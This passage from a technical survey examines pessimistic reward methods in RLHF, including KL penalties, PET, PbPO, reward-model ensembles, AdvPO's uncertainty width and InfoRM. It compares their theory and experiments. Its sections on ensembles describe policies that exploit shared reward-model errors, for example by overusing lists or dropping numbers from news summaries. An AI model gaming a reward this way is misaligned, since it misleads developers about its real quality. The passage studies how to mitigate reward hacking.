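PET's first IMDB run scored 98.3, so the mean implies about 93.9 for the second, which is below DPO. On summaries, PET scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. Its advantage was clearer in direct comparisons, where the judge chose PET's summaries over PPO's 57 per cent of the time, but it chose them over DPO's only 51 per cent of the time. RPO did worse than plain DPO on both tasks, and χPO beat DPO on summaries by less than the standard errors. The extra pessimism in these two methods therefore brought no clear benefit at this scale. However, Xu's group had to write their own version of χPO, and they removed RPO's default prompt template because the template reduced performance.

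### Is the KL penalty too pessimistic?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty excludes good policies. Their PET policy was far from the reference and still performed well, and adding the penalty to the PET reward lowered the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 per cent. They also argue that the penalty worsens the theoretical bound, since it counts against a competing policy that is far from the reference even if the data cover that policy well. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, has the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary" and adds that PET greatly reduces the ordinary reward model's bias towards long responses.

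The experiment shows that a policy can do without the KL penalty if the reward has been through PET, but it doesn't show that dropping the penalty helps much. Training on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty came within a point of PET's win rate and needs no additional training stage. The PPO comparison used a single penalty weight. A weight that suits an ordinary reward is probably too heavy for one that is already pessimistic, so the drop to 36.0 may reflect poor tuning. A fairer test would try a range of weights with each reward and compare the best results.

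The judge is also a learned model, and it may be unreliable on text from a policy that is 114 nats from its starting point. Xu and colleagues report no human evaluation. The IMDB results avoid this problem because the classifier defines the true reward there, but they vary the most between seeds.

A developer may also want to stay near the starting model for reasons unrelated to reward errors. Barla and colleagues include the KL term in the goal so that the trained model keeps the starting model's useful properties, such as abilities the comparisons never test. The penalty isn't over-pessimistic if closeness is part of the goal, but it is a crude substitute for a measure of uncertainty if the goal is only the true reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, which fits that second description.

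The chi-squared argument makes the opposite criticism, that a KL penalty is too lenient with rare responses. Both criticisms can be right, because KL divergence depends only on probabilities. A KL penalty therefore penalises a move towards responses that people have compared thousands of times as much as an equally large move towards responses nobody has compared, so it can be too strict about the first and too lenient about the second.

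### PbPO collects new comparisons during training

Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, combines pessimism with new data collection. The method, PbPO, runs in episodes, each using the previous episode's policy as its reference. In each episode, PbPO first trains an "enhancer" policy to produce responses that differ from the reference policy's in poorly tested directions, as measured by the inverse-covariance norm from the linear case. It then collects labels for pairs with one response from each policy. Finally, it solves FREEHAND's max-min problem on all comparisons so far, using the same likelihood set with a slackness of order $d\log(k)$ in episode $k$, where $d$ is the number of features.

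If the previous policy is the reference and the confidence set contains the true reward, each new policy is at least as good as the last one, by the argument in the first section. The new comparisons also improve data coverage, which pessimism alone cannot do.

Jia's implementation replaces the confidence set with the weighted likelihood penalty that Zhan and colleagues suggested for FREEHAND, and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward. The policy step has no KL penalty. The weight $\beta$ is a hand-picked constant that multiplies the total log-likelihood, so the implied radius of the set again depends on the policy. With $\beta=0.04$, one of the values Jia tested, the radius is 25 for a policy whose relative value has a standard error of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard error of 0.01. PbPO therefore applies strong pessimism to poorly tested policies and almost none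 to well-tested ones.

This approximation may have been unnecessary. The reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the features are fixed and the linear theory applies if the true reward is linear in them. The exploration step already maintains the covariance matrix of feature differences. PbPO could use a similar matrix to calculate the worst-case value with the ellipsoid formula, instead of searching for the least favourable reward by gradient descent.

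Jia ran 300 episodes of 32 comparisons each, with labels from GPT-4. The average accuracies on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO on fixed data | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

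The other online methods also collected new comparisons, so fresh data alone does not explain PbPO's lead. Removing the enhancer policy lowered final performance, and replacing the max-min step with ordinary reward learning followed by policy training lowered it significantly more. This is some of the better evidence that training against an adversarial reward helps a language model.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from a well-sized confidence set. Jia tried weights from 0 to 0.1, and performance was best at 0.04 and 0.1, where the constraint on the reward was tightest and the pessimism weakest. With a weight of zero, the reward model did not learn properly. Jia measured benchmark accuracy rather than the gap between learned and true rewards, so the experiments do not show whether PbPO reduced over-optimisation.

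The regret bound assumes linear rewards and requires far more comparisons than these experiments used. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, it requires on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. With 4,000 features, $\kappa=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 40 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas PbPO collected 9,600.

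## Disagreement among several reward models

APPO, PET and PbPO all search for a reward under which a policy performs poorly. A simpler way to get a cautious reward is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls this the predominant approach. A response on which the models disagree gets a lower score, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm or best-of-n sampling can use directly.

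### What differs between the models

The simplest way to make the models disagree is to train each with a different random seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five copies of one pre-trained network on identical comparisons. The seed set only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. This method requires five fine-tuning runs, plus five evaluations of every response during policy training.

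Bootstrapping gives each model its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original comparisons. Refitting a simple statistical model to such datasets shows how much its estimate would vary with fresh data. But a bootstrap sample as large as the original contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct comparisons. Coste's group gave every model all the data because training on less data produces worse models.

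With either method, all the models usually start from the same pre-trained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pre-training too. They pre-trained T5 language models from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of training text. This option requires by far the most compute, because pre-training usually takes much more than fine-tuning a reward model.

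Some ensembles save memory by sharing most of the network. Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices added to a large frozen network, so an ensemble of adapters needs only one copy of that network. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that such models are too similar for their disagreement to measure uncertainty satisfactorily, and adds a term to the training loss that makes them differ more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear output layers on one shared network and reports about the same gold reward as with three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that adapters were more effective than linear output layers against reward hacking in an earlier comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers ensembles too resource-intensive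 for large models in online training, and proposes a conformal reward model, for which it claims a separate coverage guarantee.

### One formula for three rules

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores. The first uses the mean, which is not pessimistic. The second uses the minimum. The third, a variance penalty, subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean.

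Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution $p$. For an ensemble of $k$ models, $p$ gives each model's score a probability of $1/k$. An imaginary adversary can replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but pays a price of $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from $p$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the likelihood multiplier of earlier sections.) The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

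$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

$$Q^*(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}.$$

The adversary therefore moves weight towards the models with low scores. Substituting $Q^*$ into the divergence produces a term that cancels the expected reward, and leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

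If the spread of the scores is small relative to $\beta$, the logarithm can be expanded as

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the third central moment, which measures skew. The three rules follow.

- As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can afford only tiny changes, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean.
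- As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. For $k$ models it never exceeds the minimum by more than $\beta\log k$.
- The variance penalty keeps the first two terms of the expansion, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. It is exact if $p$ is a normal distribution.

Eisenstein's group also tried subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance. This corresponds to an adversary whose divergence has a fixed limit instead of being penalized. For a normal distribution, a limit of half a nat lets the adversary lower the mean by up to one standard deviation.

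Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, which earlier sections call $\eta$. The two weights have different roles, but they say they equate them for simplicity. Each reward model has its own best policy under the KL penalty. Apart from constants for each prompt, averaging the rewards is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of these policies' probabilities, and taking the minimum reward is equivalent to taking the lowest probability, as PEPO does. The formula with $\beta=\eta$ gives the harmonic mean, which lies between the lowest probability and the geometric mean.

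However, this choice of $\beta$ puts a much larger weight on the variance penalty than has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL weight of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the formula gives a $\lambda$ of 50. At $\beta=0.01$, the exact formula for five models is within 0.02 of the minimum, so the variance penalty approximates it poorly unless the models almost agree. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments with reward models that test their setting.

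The derivation does not establish that a developer should be pessimistic, either. The same paper derives a second formula, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty, without an adversary. Under that formula, disagreement raises a response's score.

### Four models and three responses

Suppose four reward models score three responses to a prompt, and response C is in fact bad.

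| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.0 | 4.0, 0.5, 3.5, 1.6 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=10$ | 2.00 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=1$ | 1.99 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Exact formula, $\beta=1$ | 1.99 | 1.54 | 3.00 |
| Variance penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.90 | −7.63 | 2.98 |
| Exact formula, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.91 | 0.64 | 2.98 |

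B has the higher mean score, but A has the higher minimum. Under the variance penalty, A ranks higher at $\beta=1$ and B ranks higher at $\beta=10$, with the switch at about $\beta=2.5$. With the exact formula at $\beta=1$, the adversary puts 71 per cent of its weight on the model that scored B at 0.5.

At $\beta=0.1$, the variance penalty gives B a score of −7.63, although no model scored it below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could produce such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the higher terms of the expansion. Even the variance is hard to estimate with five models, since its standard error is about 71 per cent of its value.

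Every rule picks C. The four models agree closely on it, so their spread gives no warning.

The minimum and the variance also depend on the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined. Subtracting 3 from all of the first model's scores doesn't change its predictions about people's choices, but it lowers the minimum to −1.2 for A and 0 for C. The minimum for B stays at 0.5, so the minimum rule now picks B. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every model's scores towards the same centre. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference response would also work.

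### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against over-optimisation in language-model training. They used Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They ran the experiments both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree.

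Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single model by up to about 30 per cent when labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when labels were flipped. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum, or by its mean with a variance penalty, showed no over-optimisation, but scoring by the mean alone did when labels were flipped.

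Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy. Four reward models worked noticeably better than three, but adding a fifth helped little.

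Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With flipped labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. The penalty therefore keeps the policy among responses on which the models agree. The evidence on whether the models are also right about those responses comes from the gold model, a stand-in for human judgement.

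### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein's group used human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They used labels for factual consistency for a third task, summarising news accurately. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five pre-trained networks with five seeds each, which gave 25 reward models.

The accuracy of these models on held-out data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but the responses they scored highest often differed. Two 3-billion-parameter models gave the top score to the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases if they shared pre-training and 26 per cent if they did not.

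The study also measures how much a reward model overestimates the summary it scores highest. On average, the models scored a random summary at 0.67 and the highest-scoring of 64 at 2.88. Models with different pre-training scored those top summaries at 2.35, which removed about a quarter of the apparent gain. Models with the same pre-training scored them at 2.63, revealing less than half as much overestimation. The true overestimate may be larger, since all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

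The next table shows how often, in per cent, best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model judged the responses. The researchers drew 64 responses per prompt for summaries and 32 for the assistant task.

| Reward | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
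| Five pre-training seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pre-training seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Ensembles helped, and those with different pre-training helped most. The mean beat the minimum in every case, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging out individual models' errors and little from pessimism. Other pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean, but only with the smaller reward models on summaries. Coste's group may have found results more favourable to pessimism because it selected from up to 12,500 responses and flipped some labels, which gave the policy more errors to exploit.

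Reinforcement learning moved the policies further. The table gives the judge's average score on the assistant task for policies trained with the 220-million-parameter reward models. A smaller KL weight allows more optimisation.

| Reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
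| Five pre-training seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pre-training seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row ends in a decline, so the ensembles delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, the ensembles' scores were still rising at the same KL weights. But the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. Evaluation with a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, revealed more reward hacking.

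Some of the shared errors are easy to see. In the human data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy produced lists in about half of its answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Policies trained against the individual models showed the same changes, so averaging the models could not remove them.

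Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensemble disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but understates uncertainty far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the news task, every reward model can also learn to favour short summaries with few facts, because they easily avoid factual errors.

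*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a signal other than disagreement. It proposes best-of-n sampling with a penalty that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The penalty could lower the score of response C even though all four models agree on it, but only if C looks unusual.

### Bootstrapped ensembles in control tasks

Ensembles take much less computation in simulated control tasks, where the reward networks are small. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace and colleagues define a likelihood set like FREEHAND's, but in practice they replace it with five networks. Each network has its own seed and bootstrap sample. The sample is 90 per cent as large as the dataset and contains about 59 per cent of the distinct comparisons. The reward uncertainty $u_R(s,a)$ is the largest gap between any two networks' rewards for action $a$ in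 state $s$. A second ensemble predicts how the environment responds to actions, and the gaps between its predictions give an uncertainty $u_T$. The policy maximises the average of the five rewards minus the penalties $\lambda_R u_R$ and $\lambda_T u_T$.

Pace and colleagues prove that this objective is a lower bound on the policy's true value if the true reward and dynamics belong to their respective confidence sets. The proof uses penalty weights of 1 and the largest gap over the whole set, which may be much larger than the gap among five networks. They acknowledge that nobody can estimate the set sizes their theory requires, and they chose the weights by hand. Both weights were 1 for the sepsis simulator, a model of intensive-care treatment, but $\lambda_R$ was 0.1 for two small navigation tasks. The proof therefore doesn't cover the penalty in those two tasks, even if the five networks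 represent the set perfectly.

They also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to request. Their method simulates trajectories from policies that might be optimal, then requests comparisons of the pairs on which the networks disagree most. In the sepsis simulator, it needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while picking uncertain pairs from the existing dataset took about 640. Disagreement can therefore help choose comparisons even if it isn't calibrated. Performance fell when they removed pessimism from the final policy, but that test removed the penalties for uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics together, so it doesn't show the effect of the reward penalty alone.

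### Why five networks are not a confidence set

Unlike a confidence set, an ensemble has no stated coverage probability. Suppose five models' errors on a response are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. All five then overrate the response with probability 1/32, so even the lowest of their scores is too high. If the errors are normally distributed and half of their variance is common to all the models, this probability rises to 1/6. With 20 such models it is still 1/21. Nobody knows how much of their error real reward models share.

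Choosing among many responses makes this worse. Even with independent errors, the chance that all five models overrate the same response is about 87 per cent when there are 64 responses. Best-of-n sampling tends to pick such responses.

Models trained from different seeds may also show little disagreement even where data is scarce. In the linear example with 100 comparisons on one feature and 4 on the other, the regularised log-likelihood has a single peak, so five models trained to convergence from different seeds would all reach the same weights and show no disagreement about the feature with 4 comparisons. Bootstrapping would produce some disagreement. A full neural network has many solutions, so different seeds can reveal uncertainty that the linearised method misses. But the models also share their regularisation, and if it shrinks every model's idle weights to zero, they will all predict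 that an untested casual tone makes no difference.

An ensemble also does not search for the least favourable reward. Training fits each model to the comparisons but does not push any of them to give the current policy a low score. If the five scores for a response are independent normal draws, the lowest is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below their common mean. By comparison, the ellipsoid for a linear reward with a hundred features extends about 11 standard errors below the estimate.

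The minimum rule can be too pessimistic because it may take its lowest scores from different models for different responses. If two models give the rewards $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the two-response example, choosing each response half the time has an average reward of 0.5 under either model, but the minimum rule scores both responses at 0. Like separate penalties in the linear case, the rule also does not guarantee that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference.

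## Uncertainty from the network's last-layer features

A confidence set can also be built from a single trained network, which takes less compute than training an ensemble of reward models. A reward model ends in a linear layer, which outputs a weighted sum of the activations just before it. If a developer freezes the rest of the network and treats those activations as known features, the reward is linear in the last layer's weights, and the ellipsoid from the linear case applies.

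### The width and what it costs

Let $\phi(x,a)$ be the $d$ last-layer activations for response $a$ to prompt $x$, and let $u_i$ again be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The developer computes

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$$

in one pass over the comparisons. If a new response differs from a reference response by $u$ in its features, the confidence width for the reward gap between them is

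$$b\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}.$$

The radius $b$ corresponds to $\rho$ in the linear case, but it must also compensate for the absence of logistic weights in this matrix.

The only thing to store is a $d$-by-$d$ matrix. LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 last-layer features, so the matrix has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A second copy of the model would take about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A new comparison with feature difference $u$ changes the inverse by

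$$M^{-1}\leftarrow M^{-1}-\frac{M^{-1}uu^\top M^{-1}}{1+u^\top M^{-1}u},$$

which takes on the order of $d^2$ operations instead of the $d^3$ of a fresh inversion. This shortcut works only while the network stays frozen. Further fine-tuning changes the features of every response, and the developer has to rebuild the matrix from the data.

### AdvPO's adversarial step

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build a policy-training method called AdvPO on this width. It solves the max-min problem over an ellipsoid of output weights, with a KL penalty. Let $u_\pi$ be the difference between the policy's average features and those of a set of reference responses. The least favourable weights are

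$$\theta_{\text{adv}}=\hat\theta-\frac{b\,M^{-1}u_\pi}{\|u_\pi\|_{M^{-1}}},$$

the same formula as for a linear reward. PPO then trains the policy on the reward $\theta_{\text{adv}}^\top\phi(x,a)$. The correction to each response's reward is a single dot product with a vector that changes as the policy moves. A response loses reward if its features point the same way as the policy's overall shift, especially in poorly tested directions, and gains reward if they point the opposite way.

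Zhang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove that AdvPO, like the policy-wide penalty in the linear case, is less pessimistic than penalising each response by its own width. Suppose half of a policy's responses lie 1 above the reference on some feature and half lie 1 below, and the width for a difference of 1 is 0.5. The per-response penalty averages 0.5, while AdvPO's penalty is zero because an error in that feature's weight cancels across the two halves. A zero penalty is correct if the reward is linear in the feature, but if people dislike any departure from the usual level, the true loss doesn't cancel.

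The proof uses the same width and radius for both methods, so it does not show that AdvPO is less pessimistic than the ensemble penalties of Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. Those penalties measure uncertainty differently and have their own manually set weights.

AdvPO's matrix also differs from the formula above. It sums $\phi\phi^\top$ over individual responses instead of $uu^\top$ over differences, so a feature appears well tested even if it cancels in every comparison. Take 100 comparisons of the two responses in Zhu and Jordan's example, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and set $\lambda=1$ and $b=1$. The matrix of differences gives the untested first feature a width of 1, but AdvPO's matrix gives it a width of only 0.1. The proof uses an inequality from bandit problems where the learner observes an outcome for each option, and that inequality can fail when people only compare options.

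The radius has no stated coverage probability either. Zhang and colleagues choose $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for a value that keeps the average width stable late in training and gives a high reward on validation prompts. The largest option gives a radius of 3.9, whereas the chi-square rule gives about 64 for four thousand features. The smaller radius might be adequate for one policy fixed in advance, but training selects the policy using the same data.

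### AdvPO's experiments

The researchers first tested the width where the gold reward was known. The gold models had 13 billion parameters, the proxy and the policy had 7 billion each, and 30 per cent of the labels were random errors. They trained the policy using PPO without a KL penalty, on Anthropic's dialogues with a helpful and harmless assistant and on Reddit summaries. As training continued, the width generally rose along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. On summaries, the width followed this gap more closely than did the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are about as large as the single proxy. Using five such models did not help.

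This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because any measure of distance from the starting policy would probably rise during training, as the gap does. A developer also needs to know whether the width identifies the overrated responses among those a policy produces at the same stage of training.

With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed close to its starting point, while ordinary PPO's gold reward rose and then declined. The researchers then trained on human preferences with a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table shows the percentages of AdvPO's wins and losses; the rest are ties.

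| Opponent | Assistant: win / loss | Summaries: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Same width, penalising each response | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five low-rank adapters | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

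AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses matter a great deal. Its lead over PPO on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also subtracts the reward of a reference response. That smaller lead is a split of 55 to 39 on only 100 summaries, and fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about one time in eight. One would expect the poor result without references, because that version is cautious about the policy's absolute score, which includes the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined. The width was useful even in the simpler method that penalises each response, which beat both PPO and the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models on both tasks.

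### Laplace approximation and Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer puts a prior distribution on the output weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed. If the prior is normal with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, the Laplace approximation to the posterior is

$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\Big(\hat\theta,\ \big(\lambda I+\textstyle\sum_i w_iu_iu_i^\top\big)^{-1}\Big),$$

where $w_i$ are the logistic weights and $\hat\theta$ now maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. The standard error for a feature difference $u$ has the same form as the confidence width. Frozen features make the approximation much safer than it is for a whole network, since the log posterior is concave and has a single peak. It still assumes that the log posterior is close to a quadratic, which may fail in directions with few comparisons.

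In directions without data, the prior determines the standard error, which therefore depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the reward unchanged, but makes the standard error in a direction without data ten times as large. The ridge term in AdvPO creates the same dependence on scale. A 95 per cent Bayesian interval contains the true reward 95 per cent of the time on average over rewards drawn from the prior, while a calibrated 95 per cent confidence interval does so for each fixed reward.

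Bayesian linear regression is simpler but assumes that people give numerical scores with normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, the curvature an observation adds depends on its features and not on the score, whereas a comparison adds almost no curvature when the choice is nearly certain.

A Gaussian process extends this regression to nonlinear rewards by using a kernel, a measure of similarity between two responses' features. Zhang and colleagues tried one on the last-layer features, with 2,000 randomly chosen training examples and the kernel

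$$k(\phi,\phi')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi-\phi'\|^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

The length scale $l$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from all the examples, the Gaussian process's standard deviation levels off at its prior value of 1, whereas the linear width keeps growing as the features get larger. The two measures behaved similarly on assistant dialogues. On summaries, the standard deviation rose between training steps 100 and 500, although the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. The linear width did not rise over those steps, which was the main reason for choosing it.

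### Annotators who differ in reliability

The intervals of Liu and colleagues handle annotators who differ in how consistently they choose the better response. Let $c$ describe an annotator, for example by age, education and familiarity with language models. The probability of preferring $a^1$ is

$$\sigma\big(s_\gamma(c)\,[\,r_\theta(x,a^1)-r_\theta(x,a^2)\,]\big),\qquad s_\gamma(c)=\psi_0(c)+\gamma^\top\psi(c),$$

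where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions and the data determine $\gamma$. A large $s_\gamma(c)$ means consistent choices, zero means guessing, and a negative value means a tendency to choose the worse response. An annotator with half the rationality of another contributes roughly a quarter of the information, because the square of $s_\gamma(c)$ multiplies each term of the information matrix.

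The log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$ if $\gamma$ is fixed, and concave in $\gamma$ if $\theta$ is fixed, but not in both together. The estimator therefore alternates gradient steps on the two. Its guarantee requires a starting point close enough to the true parameters and only a weak interaction between the two sets of parameters. With enough steps, the error in $\theta$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution with covariance $\tilde{\mathcal I}^{-1}$, where

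$$\tilde{\mathcal I}=\mathcal I_{\theta\theta}-\mathcal I_{\theta\gamma}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\theta}$$

and each $\mathcal I$ is a block of the information matrix per comparison. The subtraction accounts for not knowing the annotators' rationality, and it widens the intervals.

Pessimistic best-of-n sampling then keeps the response with the highest lower bound,

$$r_{\hat\theta}(x,a)-q\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,a)^\top\tilde{\mathcal I}^{-1}\phi(x,a)}{n}},$$

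where $q$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss relative to the best candidate falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and that the data need to cover only the best responses. That proof requires the whole ellipsoid to contain the true weights. For the 2,048 features in their experiments, this takes a $q$ of about 46 under the chi-square rule.

In simulations with three features, the 95 per cent intervals for rewards contained the true value 92 to 94 per cent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 per cent with 600. The language-model application, which takes its features from the pre-trained model OPT-1.3b, is much further from the large-sample theory. It has about 34,000 training comparisons, or only 17 per feature, compared with at least 67 per feature in the simulations.

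For the best-of-n test, another language model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score.

| Candidates per prompt | Gold score, ordinary | Gold score, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound improved the score at every size, by 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. It also helped in 12 of 15 comparisons that added other penalties, such as one on KL divergence. But it did not prevent over-optimisation, as both rules lost about 17 per cent of their score between 40 and 128 candidates.

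The paper also miscalculates its intervals for the gap between two answers' rewards. It adds the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers independently. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance uses the difference between the two feature vectors and is much smaller for similar answers. In a comparison of two language models on 805 prompts, the intervals produced a win rate of 50.4 per cent, or just six more wins than losses. Overly wide intervals may have turned many real differences into ties.

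### A penalty in a compressed feature space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the features before measuring distances in feature space. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a layer that passes on a noisy, compressed description of each response. Training maximises the usual log-likelihood minus a penalty on how much that description reveals about the response. This should lead the network to keep what predicts people's choices and discard the rest, such as length.

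The researchers next run the supervised model, from which policy training starts, and record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its responses in the compressed space. During policy training, they subtract a fixed multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(x,a)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

from the reward, where $h$ is the compressed description of the response. They state that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism in the compressed space and give a proof.

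A linear reward makes the connection easy to see. Suppose the reward is linear in $h$, every logistic weight is 1/4, and each of $n$ comparisons pairs two independent responses from the supervised model. The feature differences then have covariance $2\Sigma$, so the information matrix is about $n\Sigma/2$. The ellipsoid penalty for a response, relative to the average one, is

$$\rho\sqrt{2/n}\;D(x,a).$$

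The experiments don't satisfy these conditions. InfoRM's reward is a nonlinear function of $h$, and the comparisons come from Anthropic's data instead of the supervised model. The developer also chooses a constant multiple, while the ellipsoid's multiple falls as comparisons accumulate. In practice, the penalty measures how unusual a response is for the supervised model, even if people have compared many responses like it.

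The tests used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. InfoRM with the distance penalty beat all three of Coste's ensemble rules on every model and dataset in the main experiments. The next table isolates the effect of the penalty by comparing policies that all use the InfoRM reward. It shows the distance penalty's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

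| Language model | Over no penalty: helpful | Over no penalty: harmless | Over KL penalty: helpful | Over KL penalty: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4 | 23 | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 22 | 35 | 6 |
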